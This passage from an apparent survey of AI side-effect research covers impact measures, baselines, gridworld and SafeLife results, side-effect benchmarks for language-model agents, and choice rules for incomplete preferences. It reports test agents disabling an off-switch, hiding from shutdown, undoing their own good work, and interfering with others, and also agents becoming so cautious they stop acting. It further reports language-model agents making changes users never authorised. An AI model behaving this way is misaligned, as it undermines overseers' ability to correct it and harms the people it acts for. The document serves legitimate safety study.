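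The coffee goal gives the robot no more reason to ask Anna before doing something she hasn't ranked than to go ahead without asking. The defender might suggest that the robot should ask, but the reason to do so has to come from some further aim. Asking takes up a minute of Anna's morning, which is itself a change in the residual, and the goal doesn't specify whether a morning with a question is better or worse than one without.

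In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot with such an aim in an assistance game, the setting of Russell's two essays. The robot can act at once, defer to the human or do nothing. They prove that it will always stay under her supervision if she is perfectly rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it will do so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, rather than relying on a single best guess.

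Benavoli and colleagues also show that forcing people to fill gaps in their preferences can undermine this deference. Suppose Anna cannot compare two options but has to pick one. She may pick the first today and the second tomorrow, which will look irrational to the robot. Earlier work on the same model found that a robot has less incentive to defer to someone it considers irrational, particularly if it is too sure of what she wants. The robot therefore has to allow for the possibility that Anna neither prefers one option nor considers them equal.

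These results support keeping gaps in a ranking, but the robot in the model defers because it is trying to serve the human. A robot with only the coffee goal would have the gaps but no motive to consult anyone about them. Even a robot with that motive cannot always rely on consultation. Wang argues that keeping a human in the loop is insufficient in many settings where AI agents make decisions, and a robot that notices the vase only as its arm swings towards it has no time to ask.

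## The argument for penalising change explicitly

If neither the coffee goal nor the gaps in its ranking protect the vase, the designer has to add something that does. The simplest addition is a penalty for breaking it. Amodei and colleagues considered this in 2016, using the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. A penalty for breaking the vase wouldn't discourage the robot from shorting out a socket or damaging the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. They therefore suggested penalising change to the environment in general. They thought one penalty might serve many tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning.

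Amodei and colleagues think the designer wants something closer to "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible". This differs from the similar-sounding "prefer coffee, all else equal". "All else equal" limits which outcomes the goal compares, whereas "avoid side effects" makes keeping everything else the same valuable in itself. Adding "avoid side effects" therefore ranks the careful plan above the quick one, which the coffee goal does not. Amodei and colleagues had in mind an ordinary reward, which makes a robot indifferent to the vase, but the same reasoning applies to a robot that has no ranking where the vase is concerned.

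### The general form of the penalty

An impact measure is a number for how much an agent changes its surroundings, which the designer subtracts from its reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a general form for such penalties. At each step, the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline, the state with which the measure compares it. The function d measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and the weight β sets how much a given departure costs.

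Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require damage. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much the owner wanted it. A suitably weighted penalty would stop the robot from breaking a vase it could walk around to save a few seconds, but would still let it make the omelette because the reward for that is larger than the penalty.

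### Three baselines

Designers have mostly chosen among three baselines:

- The starting state is how the kitchen was when the robot began.
- The inaction baseline is how the kitchen would be now if the robot had done nothing since then.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is how the kitchen would be now if the robot had done nothing in place of its latest action, but had otherwise acted as it did.

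Only the inaction baseline is the same as the default outcome, so it matches the definition of a side effect used for the coffee and the vase.

The starting state is easy to record, but comparing against it also counts changes that the robot did not cause. If the cat is about to knock over the vase, the robot will be penalised for the breakage unless it stops the cat. Anna would be glad if it did, but the robot would also have a reason to take food away from someone about to eat it, since eating is irreversible too. Krakovna and colleagues use the term interference for an agent preventing changes that others cause in order to keep its penalty down.

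The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the cat breaks the vase and the person eats the food in the baseline as well. But it can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good its task did. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline and brings a penalty at every step. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which avoids further penalties. A robot rewarded only once for delivering coffee could have the same reason to pour the coffee away afterwards.

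*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline compares the state after each action with the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the robot incurs no further penalty. But a comparison made immediately after each action misses delayed effects. When a robot puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, it would fall even if the robot did nothing, so the comparison never penalises the breakage. Turner and colleagues therefore also simulate the robot doing nothing for some steps from each of the two states, and compare the results.

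Both inaction baselines need a definition of doing nothing. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot carrying a heavy box is hardly passive if it suddenly stops. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, the stepwise baseline is always a crash, and the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

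### Relative reachability

One way to define d is by whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, a measure Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. But the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette would then have no reason to avoid breaking a vase.

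Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Write R(a; x) for how easily the agent can reach state x from state a. In the simplest version, in a predictable world, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it cannot. The measure is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of possible states and the sum runs over all of them. For each state, the formula asks how much harder it is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. It ignores states that have become easier to reach, and averages the losses.

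The coffee and vase example has four states. Suppose the robot can pour coffee away but cannot mend a vase. From the inaction baseline, (no coffee, intact), it can reach all four.

| Plan | Resulting state | States within reach | Relative reachability penalty, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | (no coffee, intact) | 4 | 0 |
| Careful | (coffee, intact) | 4 | 0 |
| Quick | (coffee, broken) | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

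If the coffee earns 10 points, the quick plan earns one more for the time it saves, and the penalty applies once, at the end, then the careful plan scores 10 and the quick plan scores 11 − 0.5β. Any weight β above 2 makes the robot take the careful plan. The designer had to supply a model in which vases can break and stay broken, but did not have to mention the vase in the objective.

If the robot cannot take the coffee back once it has delivered it, the careful plan puts both states without coffee out of reach. That plan then incurs a penalty of 0.5β, even though the owner asked for coffee. The quick plan leaves only one state within reach and incurs a penalty of 0.75β. The robot now takes the careful plan only if β is between 4 and 20. It breaks the vase if β is lower and does nothing if β is higher.

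Relative reachability also adds a smaller penalty for each further vase broken. If the vases can break independently, breaking one puts half of the states out of reach, breaking two puts three quarters out of reach, and breaking ten puts 99.9 per cent out of reach. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore larger than for breaking one, but barely larger than for breaking ten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, which might help.

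In another version, R decreases as the number of steps needed to reach a state increases. This version also slightly penalises changes the robot can undo, such as pushing a chair out of place, because undoing them takes time.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues justify their penalty by the need to correct mistakes in the reward. They describe reward design as a repeated process in which the designer writes a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designer notices what is wrong and tries again. If a factory robot has already smashed an expensive machine, correcting its reward comes too late. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal, whatever that turns out to be. This argument doesn't assume that people have already arranged the world to their liking, as an argument based on the value of the present state does. It resembles the argument that a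 robot should avoid breaking a vase until it has learned what the owner thinks of it.

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward, and the robot estimates how well it could pursue each of them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then devoted itself to that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation adds up the changes:

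penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The robot then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight, which does the same job as β. The scale is usually the total the robot could get on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by it stops the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

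Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and watering a plant, and each is worth 1 as long as the robot can still do it. Knocking over the vase reduces the value of the flower goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the plant goal at 1. The penalty is 1 and the scale is 2, so the robot loses λ/2 of reward. Walking round the vase changes the two values only through a small delay, so the robot loses almost no reward.

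The flower goal makes this example easy, since it mentions the vase. Turner and colleagues instead generated auxiliary rewards at random, without including the correct one. They reasoned that whatever hinders one goal tends to hinder others, because a broken vase hinders every goal that involves vases and spilt paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. In their tests, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. If goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random draws to find a goal that happened to protect the right thing.

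Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues did this to discourage a robot from hiding when its designers are about to switch it off. If the robot did nothing, it would lose its ability to pursue any goal, so keeping that ability by hiding counts as a gain. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every change can also hinder desirable ones.

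Relative reachability is roughly a special case of attainable utility preservation. If the designer supplies one auxiliary goal per state, each giving a reward of 1 for reaching that state, the robot's ability to pursue these goals is its ability to reach the states.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derived a similar incentive in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* from the assumption that the owner will want something else done later. On this account, side effects matter because the next task starts from whatever state the robot leaves behind. The robot therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task, such as putting flowers in the vase. A task that takes n steps is worth γⁿ, where γ is slightly less than 1, and a task that has become impossible is worth nothing.

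By itself, this reward encourages interference, since food that somebody eats is no longer available for any future task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far. The robot earns credit for a future task only if this second agent could complete it too, and only as much credit as the slower of the two would earn. By their formal definition, an incentive to interfere exists if some behaviour earns more of the extra reward than following the default course when the reward for the present task is set to zero. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in predictable worlds, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

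Krakovna and colleagues also found a fault in the stepwise baseline. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The penalty for opening the door includes the predicted breakage, whether or not the robot later closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. They recommend running the inaction baseline from the beginning instead, which gives the robot a reason to close the door.

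That recommendation brings back the risk of offsetting. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both return the world to what it would have been without the robot, so a penalty on departures from the baseline tends to encourage both. The simplest form of relative reachability can distinguish between them, because rescuing a vase puts no state out of reach, so there is nothing to offset. But it counts only losses of reachability, and in a 2018 test that used this penalty with the inaction baseline, the agent disabled its off-switch.

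### Tests in small gridworlds

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds built to expose particular failures. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure, then scaled its performance so that 1 stood for the desired behaviour and 0 for the failure under test.

In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to its own goal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty that used the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. With either inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1.

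The second world contained the vase on the conveyor belt. With no penalty, the agent rescued the vase and scored 0.98. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt in three of the four versions tried. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline worked well.

The agent needed a penalty only in the third world. There it had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route jammed the box in a corner, where nothing could move it again. Agents with no penalty scored 0. So did agents with the unreachability measure, because either way of pushing the box made the starting state unreachable. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility measure scored close to 1 with every baseline.

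A badly designed penalty therefore did more harm than no penalty in the first two worlds. Krakovna and colleagues also tuned the penalty's weight separately for each world, choosing the value that performed best on a measure hidden from the agent. An owner who had such a measure could use it as the reward.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2019, with 30 random auxiliary goals and five worlds. Their full version of attainable utility preservation uses the stepwise baseline and penalises both gains and losses. Each of the other versions in the table changes one of these choices.

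| Penalty | Crate near a corner | Person in the way | Off-switch | Vase on a belt | Pallet moving towards a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Attainable utility, full version | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Attainable utility, starting state | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
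| Attainable utility, losses only | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |

To succeed, the agent had to leave the off-switch alone and accept shutdown in one test, and avoid interfering with the pallet in another. Relative reachability failed the same two tests as attainable utility did with the same design choices. Turner and colleagues therefore expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. Success in these tests depended mostly on the baseline and the treatment of gains, rather than on whether the penalty counted states or goals.

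In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task method in the sushi and box worlds, among others. The exact method produced no interference and no side effects when it included the imaginary second agent, but without that agent, the real one took the sushi in every episode. They also built two puzzles, one with two boxes and one with three, in which the boxes stood between the agent and some coins. With no extra reward, the agent caused two side effects per episode in the smaller puzzle and three in the larger. With the exact method, it caused none in the smaller puzzle, but the method ran out of memory on the larger one. With a neural network that approximated the method, the agent caused 0.53 side effects per episode in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger.

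### Tests in SafeLife

Gridworlds of this kind have a few dozen states and one side effect to avoid. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in some places or removing red cells from others. The reward doesn't account for the fragile green patterns nearby. Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and don't use this score in training.

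Agents were trained with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels where nothing moved by itself, a moderate penalty gave a reasonable compromise between completing their goals and avoiding side effects, although safety remained poor. With larger penalties, the agents tended towards inaction and never completed their goals. The penalty performed much worse on levels with "spawners", which create new cells at random. An agent in an otherwise empty region of spawners would destroy them rather than let them produce new patterns. Unlike the sushi world, these levels were not designed to provoke interference.

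In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random, and a neural network learned to compress each of the agent's observations into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen what it represented. The agent learned how to increase the number, and then trained on its real task with a penalty for changing its ability to increase it.

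| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty | Simple starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than attainable utility |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | fewer side effects than attainable utility, less reward |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than attainable utility, less reward |
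| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

Compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm on the task reward alone, attainable utility preservation reduced side effects on all four tasks, but by very different amounts. On two of the three tasks without spawners, the simple penalty on change from the starting state prevented more damage, since the agent was the main source of change there. Attainable utility preservation had its clearest advantage on the task with spawners, where the starting state is a poor baseline.

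Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained them in. In a further experiment on the first task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds, although the penalty still helped. The results with four or eight auxiliary goals surprised them, because extra goals had reduced side effects in the small gridworlds. They had expected that a penalty for breaking things would protect goals they could not specify. It did, but they could not fully explain why one arbitrary goal worked as well as it did.

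### Objections

The designer has to choose the weight, and both extremes fail. In SafeLife, raising the final weight of attainable utility preservation from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the robot could pursue no auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the whole scale, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, where λ is the weight. With any weight above 1, the robot was better off not finishing. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and reducing it until the robot does something useful. This is safer than starting low, but the first useful plan may still be harmful. In the version of the vase example where coffee is irreversible, the robot adopts the careful plan first as the weight falls. But if the only route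 went past the vase, lowering the weight would eventually make the robot break it.

The designer also has to decide what counts as change. Relative reachability needs a list of states, and attainable utility preservation needs a set of auxiliary goals. Neither requires the designer to name the vase, but a penalty can protect the vase only if the robot's model or its auxiliary goals distinguish a whole vase from a broken one. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which is either an unchanging part of the room or a constant source of change, depending on how the designer represents it. Exact relative reachability also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

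A penalty on change also applies to harmless and welcome changes. Bea wants her vase broken, but relative reachability penalises the robot as much for breaking hers as for breaking Anna's. In tests by Shah and colleagues, it also discouraged the robot from replacing the toy train's battery. The simplest version of relative reachability also fails to penalise some unwelcome changes, because it ignores any change that the robot can undo. For example, the robot could leave Anna's keys in the freezer without penalty.

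Measuring damage by what the robot can still do has a deeper problem. Suppose a robot can buy a new vase, and its model does not distinguish one vase from another. If it breaks the old one, it can still do almost everything it could before, even if the vase belonged to Anna's grandmother. The more a robot can replace or repair, the less a penalty based on this measure protects things that are valuable because of their history. A person who cannot afford a replacement may also lose an option that the robot keeps.

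A defender of the penalty can answer that even a rough one is better than none if the robot would otherwise smash anything to save ten seconds. This reply is strong for accidents like the broken vase, where the damage is permanent and easy to avoid. It is weaker when the task itself is to change things, as in clearing out a house. In both cases the penalty provides the protection, so its success is not evidence that "all else equal" discourages side effects.

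### Language-model agents

Most experiments on impact measures date from 2018 to 2020 and used small simulated worlds. More recent work concerns agents built on language models, which act by sending emails, editing calendars and calling other software tools. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable utility penalty to such agents and adjusted its weight automatically as outcomes came in. *Small agents should know what their tools do*, also from 2026, describes a guard called POLAR that uses reversibility more directly, by blocking actions that are hard to reverse. It also notes that a widely used protocol lets software providers label a tool as destructive, although the label is only advisory.

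Other researchers measure side effects without measuring how much an agent changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 office tasks, each with a list of changes the user has authorised. Any other change counts as a side effect, apart from some routine bookkeeping. For instance, if a user asks an agent to answer a customer's email and it also comments on a linked repair ticket, the comment counts as a side effect.

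Eleven language models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes followed ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The agents were told to ask in such cases, but in 38.8 per cent of these runs they acted without asking. Excluding ambiguous requests, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 88.1 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6 per cent, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent.

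Unlike an impact measure, an authorisation list needs no baseline or weight, and it does not count a large change as a side effect if the user asked for it. But someone has to write the list, and it records only what is permitted, not how harmful a violation is, so a trivial extra comment and a disastrous email to the wrong customer each count as one violation.

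## How to choose between outcomes that the goal does not rank

An impact measure protects the vase by changing the robot's objective. A designer could instead leave the gaps in the coffee goal's ranking and specify how the robot should act when it meets one. This requires a choice rule, which selects an action based on a ranking. The obvious rule for a complete ranking is to take the best available option, but several rules look sensible for a ranking with gaps, and they differ greatly in how well they protect the vase.

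The undominated rule allows any option that no other available option beats. Gustafsson (2022) calls it the Maximization Rule in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending expected utility theory. In the running example, the careful plan beats staying put, and nothing beats the careful plan or the quick plan, so the robot may take either plan.

Under the default rule, the robot may depart from the default outcome only for an option that ranks above it. Only the careful plan ranks above staying put, so the robot may not take the quick plan. By itself, this rule would also let the robot stay put. Adding the undominated rule excludes staying put, because the careful plan ranks above it, so only the careful plan is left. From here on, "the default rule" means the two rules combined.

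### Five rules and one cup of coffee

Other choice rules need numbers, which a bare ceteris paribus goal does not supply. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to the owner, and she has told the robot that the delay from taking care is worth −0.1. She has to state this trade-off because a delay changes the residual, so the coffee goal alone does not rank late coffee against no coffee. An intact vase is worth v more to her than a broken one, but the robot knows only that v lies between −3 and 3.

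| Plan | Value to the owner | If v = 3 | If v = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | v | 3 | −3 |
| Careful | 0.9 + v | 3.9 | −2.1 |
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One plan now ranks above another if it is worth more for every possible v. The careful plan is always worth 0.9 more than staying put. The quick plan is worth 3.1 more than the careful plan if v is −3 but 2.9 less if v is 3, so neither ranks above the other. The quick plan and staying put are also unranked. The undominated rule therefore still allows both the careful and the quick plan, and the default rule still allows only the careful one.

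A robot that maximises average value needs probabilities for v. If it treats each positive value as exactly as likely as the matching negative one, v averages zero. The quick plan is then worth 1.0 on average, the careful plan 0.9 and staying put 0, so the robot chooses the quick plan and breaks the vase.

Another robot might try to limit its worst-case regret. A plan's regret is how far its value falls short of the best available plan's value, given the true v. The careful plan's regret is largest when v is −3, where it gives −2.1 and the quick plan gives 1, a regret of 3.1. The quick plan's regret is largest when v is 3, where it gives 1 and the careful plan gives 3.9, a regret of 2.9. Staying put has a worst-case regret of 4. The quick plan is therefore best by a small margin, and this robot also breaks the vase. If care carried no penalty, the careful and quick plans would tie on worst-case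 regret, as they do on average value, so here too a trivial convenience decides what happens to the vase.

Under the last rule, the robot chooses the plan with the best worst-case gain over the default outcome. The careful plan gains 0.9 over staying put whatever the vase is worth. The quick plan gains 1 − v, which falls to −2 when v is 3, so the robot takes the careful plan.

This last robot spares the vase because it compares each plan with the default, not just because it is pessimistic. A robot that considered only the worst value each plan could have would break the vase. The worst values in the table are −3 for staying put, −2.1 for the careful plan and 1 for the quick plan, so it would choose the quick plan to avoid being left with an ugly vase. But this choice depends on where the designer puts zero. The table scores a broken vase as 0 and an intact one as v, and a designer could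 express the same preferences by scoring an intact vase as 0 and a broken one as −v. The worst values would then be 0, 0.9 and −2, and the robot would choose the careful plan. Measuring gains from the default outcome removes this dependence on an arbitrary zero.

Minimising worst-case regret still has practical advantages. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compared it with maximising the worst-case result for agents that are uncertain of their reward and can question the user. The agents that minimised worst-case regret ended up much closer to the best possible result. But this rule gives losses from excessive caution the same weight as losses from damage, and in the vase example the possible loss from caution is slightly larger.

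### What changes when the robot learns more

Under the average rule, the robot protects the vase if it expects v to be more than 0.1, the value it loses by being careful. If it expects v to be 0.5, the careful plan is worth 1.4 on average and the quick plan is still worth 1.0. Evidence that people have already arranged the world to their liking could lead the robot to expect a v above 0.1, and weak evidence would be enough here because the threshold is so low.

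The regret rule ignores probabilities. Suppose the robot comes to believe there is a 90 per cent chance that v is 3 and a 10 per cent chance that it is −3. The vase is now worth 2.4 on average, so the average rule strongly favours care. The regret rule still favours the quick plan, because the worst cases are the same. It switches only if the robot can rule out the lowest values of v. For example, if v cannot be below −2, the careful plan's worst-case regret falls to 2.1, against 2.9 for the quick plan.

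If the robot learns that v lies between −3 and −1, the quick plan beats both alternatives outright. All five rules then choose it, including the two that protected the vase before. So those two rules don't make the robot preserve something it knows its owner wants to get rid of.

The default rule and the worst-case gain rule agree in the original example, but not if coffee is worth much more. Suppose it is worth 5, with the same cost of care and the same range for v. The quick plan then beats staying put by at least 2, because the vase is worth at most 3. The default rule therefore allows both the quick plan and the careful plan, and does not choose between them. The worst-case gain rule still chooses the careful plan, because its worst-case gain is 4.9 and the quick plan's is 2. So when the robot has numbers to work with, the default rule protects the vase only if the vase might be worth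 more than the coffee. A bare coffee goal sets no limit on what the vase might be worth, so it never ranks the quick plan above staying put.

### The same choice without the careful plan

Now suppose the only route to the coffee machine goes past the vase and the robot cannot avoid breaking it. Staying put is still worth v, and the quick plan is still worth 1.

| Choice rule | With the careful plan | Without the careful plan |
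|---|---|---|
| Undominated | careful or quick | quick or staying put |
| Default | careful | staying put |
| Best average value | quick (1.0 against 0.9) | quick (1 against 0) |
| Smallest worst-case regret | quick (2.9 against 3.1) | quick (2 against 4) |
| Best worst-case gain over the default | careful (0.9 against −2) | staying put (0 against −2) |

Under the average rule, the robot now spares the vase only if it expects the vase to be worth more than 1, because sparing it means no coffee rather than a slightly later coffee. The two rules that compare every plan with the default make the robot do nothing, which is a serious drawback if most useful tasks require some change.

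### Bewley's inertia assumption

The default rule comes from economics. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, called it the inertia assumption. He began with Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. In Bewley's theory, a person facing uncertainty has a set of probability distributions in mind. She prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set, so many pairs of gambles are unranked. Bewley assumed that she never chooses an option when she prefers another available one, and that she leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. He wrote that without inertia, choices between unranked options would be arbitrary.

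Bewley wanted to explain, among other things, why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. Suppose Anna puts the chance of rain between 30 and 50 per cent, while Bea puts it between 40 and 70 per cent. A ticket pays £1 if it rains. Anna will sell one only for more than 50p, and Bea will buy one only for less than 40p, so they do not trade. If each had a single probability, say 40 per cent for Anna and 55 per cent for Bea, both would expect to profit if Anna sold Bea a ticket for 50p. The range of possible values for v in the vase example plays the same role as the range of probabilities in this one.

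In the first of Bewley's three versions of inertia, however, the status quo is whatever the person was already planning to do when an unexpected option appeared, which may differ from doing nothing. Suppose the robot is already hurrying towards the vase when it discovers a slower way round. The slower plan does not rank above the quick one, so Bewley's inertia would keep the robot on course to break the vase. Inertia protects the vase only if the designer also decides that the robot should compare its plans with doing nothing.

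Later economists used similar ideas to explain status quo bias, people's tendency to stay with what they have. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) develops a theory of choice that allows for this bias and includes the standard theory as a special case. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) describes such choices as a two-stage process. A person first discards the options that do not appeal to her given what she already has, then takes the best of the rest. In one version of the model, an option passes the first stage only if it does well enough against the status quo on each of several criteria. A robot built this way would discard the quick plan in the original example. If coffee were worth 5, both plans would pass, and a robot that then compared average values would take the quick one.

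*Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler, 2004) contrasted incomplete preferences with the more usual explanation of status quo maintenance, that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler objected that if preferences change in this way, nobody can judge whether a person's decisions make her better or worse off. *Choices without preferences* (2025) used incomplete preferences to explain status quo maintenance and several other apparent anomalies, such as the sunk cost effect.

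The bias can be large. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment in which almost half the participants who were free to choose between two goods picked the first, but about 90 per cent of those given the first good at the start kept it. This is evidence about how people behave, and a designer still needs a reason to build the same tendency into a robot.

### Why doing nothing should be special

The best reason for the default rule is that it protects owners with opposite tastes. Anna treasures her vase and Bea wants hers broken, but both prefer the outcome of the careful plan to the outcome of doing nothing. If its model of the world is right, a robot that follows the default rule will leave neither of them worse off than if she had not switched it on. A robot that follows the undominated rule could break Anna's vase and leave her with a value of 1, when doing nothing would have given her 3.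 But the default rule gives Bea less than she could have had. If v is −3, she gets −2.1 from the careful plan and would have got 1 from the quick one.

This guarantee compares the result with doing nothing, but why should that comparison matter more than any other? *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) points out that in the standard model of rational choice, only features relevant to a person's preferences influence her decision, so the label "status quo" should make no difference. Bewley conceded that inertia is "not a consequence of rationality" but defended it as an extra assumption that a rational person may adopt. He thought it can simplify her life because she changes her plans less often and has fewer new options to consider.

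The objection is strongest when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome. If the cat is about to knock over Anna's vase, the goal does not rank fetching the coffee and catching the vase against the default outcome, so the default rule would forbid catching the vase. The undominated rule would at least permit it.

Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a bias towards the status quo is fully rational in some cases, and discusses the view that it is reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist. On that view, the reason to protect a vase is that it is valuable, which the robot does not know. If the robot did know, it would have the same reason to catch the vase when the cat knocks it, so the view supports looking after valuable things more than it supports inaction.

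A default can also carry information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of an employee who does not know how much to pay into her pension. If she believes that a benevolent administrator set the default to the most common choice, she may do well to accept it. The robot has less reason to accept its default, because nobody chose the consequences of its inaction. Those consequences are informative only to the extent that the present state of the kitchen reflects what its owner wants.

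### Sequences of choices

The standard objection to gaps in a ranking is that they can expose an agent to a money pump, a series of exchanges that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Gustafsson argues that money pumps give compelling support to completeness, the axiom that rules out such gaps, and to every other axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. He accepts that a convincing money pump must work even against an agent that knows in advance what choices it will face.

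Suppose the robot has delivered the coffee and the vase is intact. It can now break the vase to clear a shelf, and it knows that if it does, a neighbour will offer an identical vase in exchange for the coffee. The robot's model does not distinguish one vase from the other. Breaking the vase moves the robot from (coffee, intact) to (coffee, broken). The goal does not rank these outcomes, so the undominated rule allows the move. Accepting the neighbour's offer then leads to (no coffee, intact). The goal does not rank that against (coffee, broken) either, so the rule also allows the trade, even though the robot has then lost the coffee and gained nothing overall.

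Planning ahead does not prevent this if the robot reconsiders at each step. At the start, it would reject any plan that ends with no coffee and an intact vase, because keeping both the coffee and the intact vase is better. It may still plan to break the vase and keep the coffee. Once it has broken the vase, it can no longer keep both, and no available option is better than the neighbour's exchange.

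Bewley replied that inertia blocks money pumps. A robot that follows the default rule would not break the vase in the first place, because (coffee, broken) does not rank above what it already has. When it accepts a change, the result becomes the new status quo, so each move improves on the previous position and the robot cannot end up worse off than it began.

The default rule can still miss improvements. Suppose the only route to the coffee goes past the vase, but the robot can buy an identical vase afterwards. Breaking the vase and replacing it leads from (no coffee, intact) to (coffee, intact), which the coffee goal favours. A robot that applies the default rule one step at a time never gets there, because the first step leads to (coffee, broken), which the goal does not rank against staying put. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the general point in a comment on *Why Not Subagents*,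 a post about agents with incomplete preferences. An agent that trades only for options it strictly prefers avoids the money pump that would make it worse off, but in other sequences of trades it misses an improvement it could have had.

Applying the default rule to whole plans solves this problem, since the plan of breaking and replacing the vase ranks above doing nothing. But the robot must keep using the original default. If it treats (coffee, broken) as its new status quo halfway through, buying a replacement no longer counts as an improvement, and it stops with the vase broken. Impact measures have a similar problem, because a baseline that updates as the agent acts can also remove its reason to repair damage. Even with a fixed default, if the shop turns out to have no more vases, the robot can reach neither the default outcome nor anything that ranks above it, and the rule doesn't determine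 what it should do.

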